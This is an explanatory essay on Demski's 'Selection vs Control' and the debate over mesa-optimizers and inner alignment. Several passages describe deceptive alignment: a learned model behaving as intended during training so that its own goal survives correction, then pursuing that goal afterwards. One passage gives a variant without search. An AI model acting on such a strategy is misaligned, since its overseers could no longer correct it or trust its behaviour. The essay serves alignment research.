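# Abram Demski's "Selection vs Control" and Its Reception in the 2019 LessWrong Review

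## What "optimizer" meant before Demski's post

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) is a short essay about the word "optimizer". AI safety researchers use the word for anything that drives a computation, or the world, towards results that rank high by some standard. Demski argued that it covers two different kinds of process: those that try out many options and pick one, and those that steer a single course of events. He posted the essay on 2 June 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. Earlier that year, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), he and Scott Garrabrant had surveyed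 the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

Garrabrant and four others had also written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the work Demski was answering. Evan Hubinger posted it to the Alignment Forum as a series on 31 May, and the paper version followed on 5 June, after Demski's reply. By then "optimizer" had two meanings in this circle. Yudkowsky's, which was more than ten years old, depended only on a system's results, while the new one depended only on its inner workings.

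### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target a process hits, and within how large a space. To get a number, list every outcome that could have come about and rank the outcomes by the preferences of the process. Then count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction, in bits:

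optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

If a process lands on the fourth-best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, four outcomes are at least that good. That is 1 in 256, or 1 in 2^8, so the process scores 8 bits. The best outcome would have scored 10 bits, and the 512th-best would have scored 1 bit, which a random draw matches or beats half the time. Each extra bit means a target half the size. Where there are too many outcomes to count, Yudkowsky replaces the count with a measure, a rule for how much weight each region of the space gets.

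The arithmetic is easy once someone has specified a space of possibilities, a preference order over them, and a baseline distribution that describes what would happen without an optimizer. Changing the baseline can greatly reduce the score. If the four best outcomes already had half the probability between them, landing on the fourth-best scores 1 bit instead of 8. Yudkowsky thought that people shift the baseline all the time without noticing. Someone who finds a solution obvious treats it as likely from the start, and so gives a machine almost no credit for finding it. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress.

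The preference order can be just as arbitrary. If someone flips a coin 30 times and declares afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, the score is 30 bits. To guard against this, Yudkowsky required that talk of a mind and its goals make the whole description of what one observes shorter. "It always comes up heads" fully describes a coin that always comes up heads, and adding that the coin wants to would only lengthen the description. Whether to call something an optimizer therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain mechanically, part by part, might have no use for talk of human goals at all. Yudkowsky also granted that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offered the formula as a standard to aim at.

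The formula does not depend on how the process reached its result. A program that checks all 1,024 options and a device that gets a single attempt both score 8 bits if both end on the fourth-best. One commenter under the post complained that the metric had no term for the number of trials. Yudkowsky replied to a related complaint, about landscapes with one hill or many, that this was a question of how much effort something takes, and that the formula was not meant to describe any particular way of searching.

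### Models that learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is narrower in scope than Yudkowsky's general theory of intelligence. It addresses the risk that training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with a goal that nobody gave it.

Programmers train a neural network by choosing an objective and a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in small steps that improve its score. The paper calls this procedure the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. Most of the time the result is a model that does the task without running a search of its own. But the model might itself run a search, for instance by predicting where different plans would lead and choosing the best. It is then a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta",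 one level down instead of up), and the standard by which it chooses is its mesa-objective. The programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

The paper uses a separate term, behavioural objective, for the goal that a system appears to pursue when observed from outside. This is roughly the goal that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, would recover. The definition is so broad that even a brick has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of doing what a brick does. A mesa-objective, by contrast, must exist inside the system and be used in its search.

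One of the paper's examples shows why a gap between base and mesa-objective would matter. A model learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, and training cannot favour one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the model may go to the door, or it may quite reliably go to the red objects. Going to the red objects would be worse than getting lost, because the model would be using all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a model pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

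They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced people who care about food, company and sex, and who sometimes decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy will not survive close scrutiny. The inner alignment problem, as they call it, is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. This problem remains even if the programmers get the base objective exactly right. They also worry that a powerful search might arise in a system where the programmers never meant to build one, and push its objective to extremes the programmers had not planned for.

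The paper's worst case is deceptive alignment, which it illustrates with a thought experiment on a toy grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the model's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The model gets five runs, and training can change it only after the first two. If it heads for B straight away, training rewrites its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. So a model that knew these facts and planned across runs would behave perfectly for as long as training lasted. The paper calls its analysis speculative and says that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

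### Why the definition concerns the inside of the system

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, and so does a planning program. An image classifier in general does not, although training has optimized it heavily. The definition depends on the algorithm that the system runs, so successful behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer.

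"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the example of a bottle cap, which Demski had thought up in conversation with the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. A human designer did the searching earlier, by considering possible ways to hold water in. Yudkowsky's approach would probably give the same verdict. One could credit the cap with some bits of optimization for preventing spills, but "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more briefly than any account of its goals. Yudkowsky's verdict depends on which description is most useful to an observer, while the 2019 verdict depends on whether the cap itself runs an algorithm.

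Hubinger explained the choice in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. When a model searches a large space by some criterion, it selects strongly for whatever meets that criterion, so it matters that the criterion is one people want. Hubinger also wanted to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training procedures have inductive biases, meaning that they tend to arrive at some models (simpler ones, for example) over others that score equally well. These biases act on a model's internals, so estimating whether they favour optimizers requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside.

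Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about the internals of neural networks anyway. Hubinger agreed with both points but thought that behaviour leaves the important question open. For example, suppose two models are trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, and one learns to reach the end while the other learns to reach the arrow. They would look the same in training, but would go to different places in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle.

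This is a good argument for caring about internals, but a weaker one for caring about search in particular. A network that does no search, and has only a trained tendency to move towards green things, could also go to the arrow, and the red-door case works the same way. Singling out search requires a further reason to think that training will produce search, or that search is what makes a wrong objective dangerous.

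The paper has an argument for the first, and it borrows Yudkowsky's bits. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and that the environment contains N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. Whatever training spends on tuning fixed habits gets spread across all N. If the model can do x bits of search for itself at run time, all x go to the situation in front of it, but training first has to spend f(x) bits on building a model that can search. The total for each situation is

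(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the authors assume that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 1,000, and let a model capable of 10 bits of search cost 100 bits to build. With only one situation, search is a waste: the total is 910 bits, against 1,000 without it. With 100 situations, the searching model gets 9 + 10 = 19 bits in each, and the model with habits alone gets 10. So the more varied the environment, the stronger the pull towards search. A second pull comes from simplicity. A recipe for solving any maze can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, and training tends to favour compact solutions.

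The authors call the formula a toy model and say that many of its simplifications are questionable. It can also favor networks that do no internal search. For many models of the time, they thought it more efficient for training to do most of the optimizing and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics instead.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" says little about whether search is what makes a wrong objective dangerous. A footnote explains that the main concern is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that the paper assumes search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. The footnote calls this assumption reasonable, but adds that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

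A system that searches through plans scores them against its world-model, its internal representation of its surroundings, rather than trying them out in the world, and that representation may be wrong. LessWrong's *Map and Territory* explains the general distinction between the map in someone's head and the territory it represents. (Yudkowsky (2012), in *Skill*, credits Korzybski with the slogan "the map is not the territory".) In the paper's example, a cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of reducing the total amount of stuff in existence, and its world-model wrongly represents the dirt it removes as destroyed. Its search may be flawless on the map, but in the territory the dirt has only moved. The robot cleans well only because of this error, and it will stop cleaning if its world-model improves.

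Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits, based on the outcome that actually occurs in the territory, while Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search, which usually runs on a map. A model can therefore search well and still achieve nothing because its map is bad. A system that achieves a lot without searching is a harder case for a theory of dangerous AI. Plants, in the paper's own account, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and a trained network might do the same far more capably, using sensors and corrections to reliably bring about one narrow result. Such a network could score as many bits as any planner by Yudkowsky's formula, but it is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition. It has no mesa-objective, so the inner alignment problem, as the paper frames it, does not arise for it. Demski thought the choice to exclude such systems "isn't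 obviously right".

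## The distinction, from a bottle cap to a chess program

*Selection vs Control* starts from Yudkowsky's picture of an optimizer as something that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Demski thought this picture hid a difference in what the possibilities are. Some processes actually try the options in the space, while others do only one thing and the other options are just things that could have happened. He had no formal statement of the difference, so he explained it with examples.

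### Simulated annealing and a heat-seeking missile

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm for problems with too many possible solutions to check them all. To find a good order for a delivery van's stops, for example, the algorithm builds a complete route, measures its length, changes the route a little and measures again. It sometimes accepts a longer route, which helps it avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the run goes on. After many rounds it outputs one route.

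In principle the algorithm can build any route. Each route gets a score immediately, and the score doesn't depend on which routes came earlier. Only the last route matters, because no van drives the others. The most basic selection process is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects the rest. A filter can't optimize much, since it gets only one pass. Repetition makes selection far more powerful, as in Demski's example of natural selection.

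His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators, the parts that change its course. Its sensor readings may reveal a lot about where to steer, but it flies only one path and gets a full result only for that path. Each turn affects both where the missile ends up and which turns it can still make. The word "control" is meant to recall control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines by feedback.

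A later LessWrong post, *Control vs Selection* (2024), contrasts the missile with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back. The user could find the target by visiting one point after another, and a wrong guess would only waste time.

### Why control is harder to measure

A simulated annealing program contains a space of options and a rule for scoring them, so anyone can judge how well it did by comparing its output with a random pick from the same space. Demski calls this "fairly objective". Someone still has to decide how much weight each option gets in the random pick, but the options themselves are not in dispute.

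A controller takes only one path, so we have to compare that path with counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the controller had acted differently or had not been there. In an invented example, a thermostat keeps a room between 20 and 21 °C. If the room would have had a 1 in 2 chance of being in that range without the thermostat, Yudkowsky's formula gives a score of 1 bit. A 1 in 8 chance gives 3 bits, and a 1 in 1,024 chance gives 10 bits.

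All three scores could describe the same room in the same week, because each depends on what the thermostat is compared with, and nothing about the thermostat determines which comparison is right. One person might compare it with a heater left on low, another with a heater that comes on at random, and a third with no heater at all.

The preference order causes a similar problem. Simulated annealing has an explicit scoring rule, but a controller may not represent its goal anywhere. An observer then has to infer a goal from the controller's behavior or choose one to measure it against. The same thermostat might score 10 bits for keeping the room at a steady temperature and close to zero for saving gas. Demski thought there was no correct choice. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong had collected other problems with Yudkowsky's measure, which Demski saw as technical faults that a better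 formula could fix. He thought this one called for a change in the concepts.

### Five cases between a bottle cap and an agent

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search with an explicit objective, which covers selection but not control. Demski went through five cases to show what this definition excludes and to ask when a powerful controller becomes an agent.

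A bottle cap may do its job very well, but it has no meaningful sensors or actuators and behaves very predictably. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps. About five years later, one commenter complicated the example by pointing out that a cap pushes back in proportion to the pressure on it until it breaks, which arguably makes it a proportional controller.

A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off to correct any difference. It represents its target explicitly, but Demski thought one could build similar devices that don't. If many sensors and actuators are connected in complicated ways, the system may have no single place that stores its target.

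Demski compared plants to very complex thermostats. They have no apparent target represented inside them, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. He was willing to call them "relatively agentic".

A guided missile has more of the parts that people associate with agents. It can use a simple world-model to track its target, and it can represent its objective within that model. Demski guessed that it then calculates its course from explicit formulas instead of comparing alternatives, though he wasn't sure how actual missiles work. If he was right, the missile has no goal in the sense that "Risks from Learned Optimization" requires. This is more awkward for the definition than the plant, which someone might exclude because it has no explicit objective. The missile has an objective, a model and a way of working out what to do, and lacks only search.

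The last case is a chess program. It has to play each game well and every move counts, so it is a controller. But chess programs usually choose a move by evaluating a great many possible moves, which is selection. Demski thought this was the best way known to build very powerful controllers, and that such a system is clearly agent-like. It also counts as an optimizer under the narrower definition.

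Demski believed that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but he didn't say exactly where or give a test for it. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power", on which bottle caps would score very low and things that set up complicated feedback loops would score high, whether or not they search. Such a measure would still need an answer to the baseline problem. He also denied that there was one true distinction that Hubinger and colleagues had missed. He wanted researchers to study the different phenomena separately and work out what each means for safety.

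### Search inside control, and control inside search

The chess program shows one way the two kinds of process fit together, with a search inside a controller. Such a controller usually searches a world-model, so one can judge it both as a selection process, by how high the options it finds rank in that model, and as a controller, by how good its results are in the world.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery robot has a stored map with 1,024 possible routes to a customer. It compares all of them and picks the shortest, so it scores the full 10 bits for selection. But a bridge on that route has closed since someone drew the map, and the robot has to turn round. If 768 of the 1,024 routes would have got it there at least as quickly, its score in the world is only about 0.4 bits.

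Demski says that for systems like this, the difference between selection and control is a difference between map and territory. Treating the 10 bits as a measure of what the robot can get done confuses the two, and this mistake annoyed him when other people made it.

But selection doesn't always take place on a map. People often design controllers by search, which may or may not use a model. Engineers can train a neural network to control a robot inside a physics simulation, which gives them many practice runs cheaply. Evolution has also produced controllers, but it "evaluates" genes in the real world, by which organisms survive. So the map/territory reading fits evolution much less well than it fits a controller that plans.

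Selection can also contain control. A good search algorithm has an effective way of choosing which option to try next. Each trial uses processing time that can't be recovered, so in this sense every choice matters and there is only one run. The whole search might look for the best route for a van, while the part that chooses what to try next aims to find that route quickly.

That part may contain a search of its own. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms build a model of which regions of the search space hold good options. An algorithm could also search such a model for the most informative option to test next, much as a scientist might plan a series of experiments. Programmers usually avoid this because the planning takes too much computation, but it can be worthwhile when each test uses a lot of resources. The field of Bayesian optimization studies how to do it. A single system can therefore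 have search inside control inside search, which makes it hard to classify whole systems as either selection or control.

### Three attempts at a definition

Demski next looked for the one feature that separates selection from control. He considered several candidates and found a counterexample to each.

**Perfect feedback.** Simulated annealing gets an exact score for every option it tries, while a missile gets full feedback only when it is too late to change course. Perhaps selection is just optimization with good feedback. If checking an option takes no resources, a process can check all of them and output the best. The more resources each check takes, the more carefully the process has to choose what to check. If a check would take infinite resources, the process has to output one option without checking any, perhaps using partial information, such as the source code of the scoring rule,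 to find a good one. Demski says the process is then purely a controller.

Classifying systems by whether their feedback is perfect doesn't match how Demski wanted to classify actual systems. Stochastic gradient descent estimates how to improve a neural network from a sample of the data, so its feedback is noisy. Calculating the true quality of a move would take a chess program too much computation, so it uses approximations, such as searching for good replies further down the tree of possible games and applying rough rules for judging a position. Demski regarded both as solidly on the selection side. Conversely, a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature would still be a controller.

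A commenter who knew control theory objected to the idea that a search turns into control as checking takes more resources. The commenter thought Demski had it backwards, because people fall back on search when they can't do control theory. Suppose a hot tub is at 60 °F and its owner wants it at 102 °F. The owner could switch the heater on and off in many different sequences, but none will do better than leaving it on while the water is too cold and off while it is too hot, so there is nothing to search for. Guided missiles are more complicated, because they have inertia, noisy sensors and a moving target, but the commenter thought the same principle applied. The guidance system estimates where the missile is relative to the course it should be on, and steers it back towards that course. Engineers often make the estimate with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements. If they know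 how much noise there is, they can calculate the best filter directly instead of trying out different ones.

Demski agreed with most of this but thought it put too much weight on the idea that search is for the unknown. He thought search works best with a good model of the situation, as in chess, where the rules are fully known and there is no chance or hidden information. Someone who knows little about a situation can't build an optimal controller, but can't set the problem up well for a search either. He also thought that people sometimes search a model when there is no direct rule for a control problem, and sometimes put a controller inside a search when a simple search would take too much computation.

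The commenter replied that control theory would still give the optimal answer, and compared search to using trapezoids to approximate an integral that can be solved exactly. But in practice the commenter didn't always do the mathematics. The day before, they had fixed an overshooting actuator by trying different settings for two minutes.

The hot tub example shows that control isn't just a fallback for when search is impractical, since a simple rule can beat any amount of trial and error. Chess shows that someone can know exactly how a system works without having a rule for the best action. Neither example counts against the distinction itself. If anything, the objection supports Demski's case against the narrow definition, because it means a system can act as well as possible without searching.

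Whether a choice affects later choices looks like a promising way to distinguish selection from control. In simulated annealing, all the options remain available, and trying one doesn't make another any better or worse. In chess, a move changes which moves are possible later. Some search algorithms consider only small changes to the last option they tried, but Demski didn't count this as an exception, because the other options are still available and the algorithm is limiting itself for efficiency.

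His counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines and doesn't know how well each one pays. The machines' odds never change, so this should be selection under the proposed definition. Demski thought it was control, because the gambler actually gets the result of every pull and so has to balance testing uncertain machines against playing the one that has done best so far.

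Suppose one slot machine pays 2 coins a pull on average and another pays 1. A gambler with 100 pulls who spends 20 of them on the worse machine gives up about 20 coins. If the task were only to name the better machine at the end, those 20 pulls would be useful tests and the lost coins wouldn't count. The two tasks differ only in whether the results along the way matter.

The distinction between offline and online algorithms leads to the definition Demski liked best. Only the end result of an offline algorithm matters, so gradient descent can produce useless networks for a million steps as long as it ends with a good one. With an online algorithm, every result matters as it comes. Few people would want to train a neural network by gradient descent in a website's live code, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. Online algorithms also have to cope with conditions that change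 while they run.

Demski thought this explained some of the confusion he had seen. Researchers originally developed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, for online use. By 2019 they very often used it offline, to produce an effective agent rather than as the agent itself. Given that use, he was less surprised that black-box optimization, which tries out candidate solutions and scores them, had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems.

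Still, he felt that the definition missed something, and he gave natural selection as a counterexample. He considered it obviously a selection process, although it seems much more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

One commenter doubted that natural selection was obviously a case of selection, and checked it against Demski's opening list of features. Natural selection can't produce just any organism, only small modifications of existing ones. It does get direct feedback on each organism. But how well an organism does depends a great deal on what evolved earlier, because other organisms make up much of its environment. And no final output matters more than the current one. Natural selection therefore meets one of the four criteria, or perhaps two, since Demski had already made allowances for searches that move in small steps. Another commenter added that evolution has no map and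 no way of going back. Demski did not respond to the first commenter's comparison.

The objection is good, and it has a consequence that the commenter didn't mention. Natural selection was Demski's only explicit counterexample to the offline/online definition, his best candidate. If natural selection is really closer to control, the counterexample fails, and his only remaining objection to the definition is his feeling that the true difference is more like the one between map and territory.

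Evolution can still arguably be called selection, since many variants exist side by side and some die out. *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"*, a later comment on LessWrong, describes evolution as both selection and control. If people try to wipe out a virus and it keeps mutating, it makes sense to say that evolution is steering the world towards states in which the virus survives. Over longer periods, organisms become so complex that it is easier to treat them as selected outcomes and ignore the many steps behind them. In this account, evolution searches through repeated control, while humans control through repeated search.

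### Two kinds of analysis

Near the end of the post, Demski tried a different approach, in which selection and control are perhaps two ways of analysing a system, from inside and from outside, rather than two kinds of system. If we call something a selection process, we say a lot about what happens inside it, namely that it tries options and evaluates them. We can call something a controller while saying very little about its insides, because what matters is how effective it is.

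One can look at a selection process from outside, as machine learning researchers do when they measure generalization error, or how badly a trained model does on data it did not see in training. They judge the training process by its single output, as if it had only one chance to produce something good. One can also look at a controller from inside, for the parts that correspond to its beliefs, goals and plans. Demski calls this the decision-theoretic view, and it turns a control problem into one that mathematical optimization can solve. Understanding a chess program takes both views, the outside one for how it does against a human opponent and the inside one for how it searches the tree of possible games.

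This handles the awkward cases better than any of the definitions. The gambler's pulls count as control if we care about the winnings, and as selection if we only want to know which machine is better. Evolution can also be either, depending on whether we are asking about the next mutation of a virus or why eyes work so well.

The two views, however, do not apply equally well to every system. Anything that acts can be judged by its results, but a thermostat has no list of options to inspect. Demski acknowledged that when a controller has no internal beliefs or goals, the analyst has to imagine what they would look like. Whether a system contains a search is still a fact about the system, and Hubinger and colleagues had based their definition on that fact.

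Demski ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused about the issue, particularly about how decision theory can apply to things in the world. Decision theory is a method for comparing an agent's options and choosing the best, as though the choice were a selection problem. But an agent in the world takes only one option, so the results of the others are again counterfactual.

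## The debate over AI systems that learn to optimize

### A reply from one of the paper's authors

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", replied to Demski in a comment under the post. He endorsed the distinction and agreed that selection and control are better seen as two kinds of analysis than as two kinds of system. He thought the paper's term "mesa-objective" roughly matched the selection view of a model, and "behavioural objective" the control view.

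This did not explain why the paper had restricted itself to search. Mikulik's main reason was how systems behave on inputs very unlike the training data. A searcher will still pick whatever option scores best on its mesa-objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. In the paper's maze with blue doors, for example, a planner with the objective of reaching red things would still find its way to them, while a network with only trained responses might get stuck at the first unfamiliar turn.

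Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in this argument. He thought a system might behave coherently across a wide range of inputs without doing any selection. He also conceded that a purely behavioural definition would be good to have, since behaviour is what ultimately causes harm, but he and his co-authors had not managed to find one. He had a more practical reason not to count all controllers as optimizers. In reinforcement learning, every trained model acts in an environment and so fills the role of a controller, which would make it hard to talk about agents that are not optimizers. His biggest worry about whether concern over mesa-optimizers was legitimate was the vagueness of all these terms.

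Demski agreed, with equally low confidence, that a controller without internal search seemed more likely to become incoherent on unfamiliar inputs. He thought much depended on whether a controller with a simple goal could itself be simple. The paper's argument that training favours search for its compactness does not cover controllers in general, but a similar argument might cover controllers like his guided missile, which has an explicit objective but doesn't search. Safety measures aimed at search could also fail to stop such a controller. Nobody had a way to prevent internal search by limiting how much processing a model does before each action, but even that might not stop a missile-like controller, which uses little processing power.

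Mikulik asked which tasks such a controller could do well. He would be somewhat surprised if the best policy for a missile that also had to choose a good target and dodge countermeasures involved no search. The evidence at the time did not settle this. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any built-in search. Mikulik doubted that they had learned to search internally, using the memory they carried from one moment to the next, but he didn't rule it out. Demski asked in reply whether a fairly complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies, counts as search. Nobody can test the claim that sophisticated behaviour requires search without first defining "search".

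The missile is a good counterexample to Mikulik's main argument, even if it is a poor model of advanced AI. It will chase a heat source it has never encountered, because its objective is separate from the formula it uses to get there. This separation seems to produce the effect that Mikulik attributed to search.

### Why search in particular?

Rohin Shah covered both works in a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, his regular summary of alignment research. He called Demski's distinction important and thought that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control. Yet he worried more about misaligned mesa-optimizers than about any other source of existential risk from AI. He expected that very capable AI would need a learned optimizer, because gradient descent is a relatively weak optimizer. These opinions are consistent only if "optimizer" includes more than systems that search.

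Shah made this explicit in a later exchange with Mikulik about a proposed experiment in which an agent is rewarded for opening chests and needs keys to open them. The agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, and would then keep collecting them in a level with far more keys than chests. Mikulik liked the proposal but warned that such a failure would not necessarily be an example of a mesa-optimizer, since the agent might not be searching. Shah didn't see why that mattered. In his view, the danger is that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation while the intended objective does not, and this can happen with or without search.

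Shah distinguished three ways to describe the problem. The broadest is that a model does something bad in new situations. The narrowest is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world-model and an explicit objective. He wanted people to worry about the case in between, where it makes sense to describe the model as pursuing the wrong goal. He thought most readers of the paper came away worried about the narrowest case.

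Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, largely came to share Demski's doubt about the restriction to search. He said that he usually used "mesa-optimizer" to mean the middle case, though he admitted that the paper's definition didn't allow it. He was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and thought the central claim was that a trained agent's own goals generally differ from the reward.

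David Manheim used the distinction in writing about over-optimization, which means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it stood for. LessWrong's tag page for *Selection vs Control* lists four posts he wrote on the subject between 2 July and 12 August 2019. He argued that mesa-optimizers are control systems built within selection systems, since training compares many versions of a model and the version it settles on then has to act. He thought this nesting made alignment harder, though he wasn't yet completely clear on the details. One possible reason is that over-optimization could happen twice, once in training and again when the trained model acts.

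The same page lists Steven Byrnes's "Mesa-Optimizers vs 'Steered Optimizers'", from July 2020. In a steered optimizer, one part of the system keeps adjusting the goals of another part while that part is learning and acting. Byrnes's example was the human brain. In the usual picture of mesa-optimization, by contrast, training produces a model that then pursues a fixed goal.

### Networks that learn to learn

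Demski returned to the subject on 18 August 2020 with "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", this time responding to reports about actual networks. A LessWrong post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, had drawn attention to experiments by the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick and his colleagues at DeepMind. They used reinforcement learning to train a network on bandit problems, the slot-machine puzzles that Demski had classed as control. Each episode was a new problem, so the network could not learn beforehand which machine paid best. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The network still improved during an episode by trying the machines and then staying with the best one. Because its weights were fixed, whatever it learned about the machines had to be in its changing internal activity.

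GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced a few months earlier, seemed to do something similar. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Some commenters doubted that this was comparable, because GPT-3 has no memory apart from the text it is processing and must work everything out again for each new word. Demski asked why that should matter if GPT-3 could do the same things.

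Demski distinguished three possibilities. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, in pursuit of an objective. A mesa-controller is anything that steers effectively towards an objective, which includes mesa-searchers, thermostat-like systems, and systems that have memorized effective actions. Mesa-learning occurs when training produces a learning algorithm that nobody asked for, and it may or may not involve search. Demski thought an inner learning algorithm was more worrying than a thermostat-like collection of habits, because it could adapt to new situations and produce clever behaviour that nobody had trained. One commenter thought he was underestimating thermostats, because most training algorithms for reinforcement learning looked like a thermostat on top of a model.

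Demski and Hubinger offered different explanations for why a network might learn to learn when a training algorithm is already improving it. Demski suggested that rewards might be so rare that training goes slowly, and that an inner learner with its own, more frequent feedback would then help. Or the training algorithm might adjust the network in steps that are too small or too rigid, and an inner learner could adapt faster. Hubinger's explanation was that training can only use the result of an action after the model has taken it. If choosing the action well already requires learning, the model has to do that learning itself.

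Mikulik was not convinced. He suspected that a network trained on bandit problems would still learn to learn even if its weights were updated after every observation. Hubinger restated the argument more generally. If every efficient way of acting nearly as well as possible includes some operation f, then either the model or gradient descent has to perform f. Gradient descent changes the model only after the model has acted, so the model must perform it. Mikulik accepted the logic but couldn't see how f could be learning. He took learning to mean a lasting change, which shows up in the next step, and by then gradient descent could have made the same change. Hubinger answered with the example of language modelling, where predicting the next words of a prompt can require working out what its writer is trying to do. Mikulik granted that this was learning in the everyday sense, but not that it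 needed an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Shah thought the bandit experiment was worth approximately nothing as evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. Doing well in a bandit problem requires choosing based on the results so far. The network uses which machines have paid out to make its next choice, just as a network trained to play the video game Pong uses the ball's position to move the paddle, and nobody calls the latter a learning algorithm. In Shah's opinion, people called the bandit network's behavior "learning" only because researchers had long studied bandit problems under that name. He also thought that any intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning would have to be able to learn without further gradient descent, so there was little point in asking how likely that was.

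Demski accepted most of this. He admitted that he hadn't read the paper closely enough to see what the researchers did, and planned to revise his post to say that the paper provided only a small amount of evidence. But he still thought the phenomenon was important. He saw a fuzzy spectrum from just learning a task, as the Pong player did, to learning how to learn. The closer a system is to learning how to learn, the less its training data constrain what it does, and the more room it has to pursue an unintended goal competently. He saw no reason for AI systems to stop moving in that direction, and came to think inner alignment problems were more likely than he had thought before.

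I think Shah's objection is right about search but doesn't undermine Demski's spectrum, which does not depend on search. The names "mesa-search" and "mesa-control" may still not be useful. A commenter under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* doubted that the distinction meant much, since the ordinary sense of "search" doesn't cover a bandit algorithm that updates its estimates of what each machine pays. If a system can approximate the result of a search without searching, then knowing that it doesn't search reveals little about what it can do.

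### Dropping search from the definition

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski went further and argued that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" doesn't require explicit search. He began by explaining that people worried less about mesa-controllers because it is hard to see why a network would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. A searcher, by contrast, can work out new strategies for whatever objective it has.

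Demski replied that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, whatever algorithm each one runs. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against, and he saw no reason to leave them out of the problem. He also doubted that anyone could say where search ends. At one extreme is brute force, which tries a huge number of strategies. Heuristic search takes some shortcuts. Binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, uses the structure of a problem but still goes through possibilities. Calculus can give the answer directly, without repetition. Then come decision trees, which do only a little computation, and finally lookup tables, which do none. Demski proposed including all of them rather than drawing a line.

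He thought that networks without search would rarely be real lookup tables. They would have to compress what they had learned, and a compressed strategy can generalize in the wrong direction. A network could also store its knowledge of the world separately from its goal and combine the two using something like calculus. Training could then raise the network's score by improving that knowledge while leaving a wrong goal in place, and the network might cooperate with training to serve that goal. This would be a version of the paper's deceptive alignment that doesn't involve search.

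Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the term "mesa-controller" covered nearly everything and asked whether it meant anything more than "capable". He preferred to speak of competent policies, some of which search or learn. Demski partly agreed, reasoning that a system that answers questions very well but has no goal beyond its current answer isn't steering the world toward any outcome, even if its answers are bad. He wanted the term to exclude "totally myopic" systems, but he wasn't sure how to define that.

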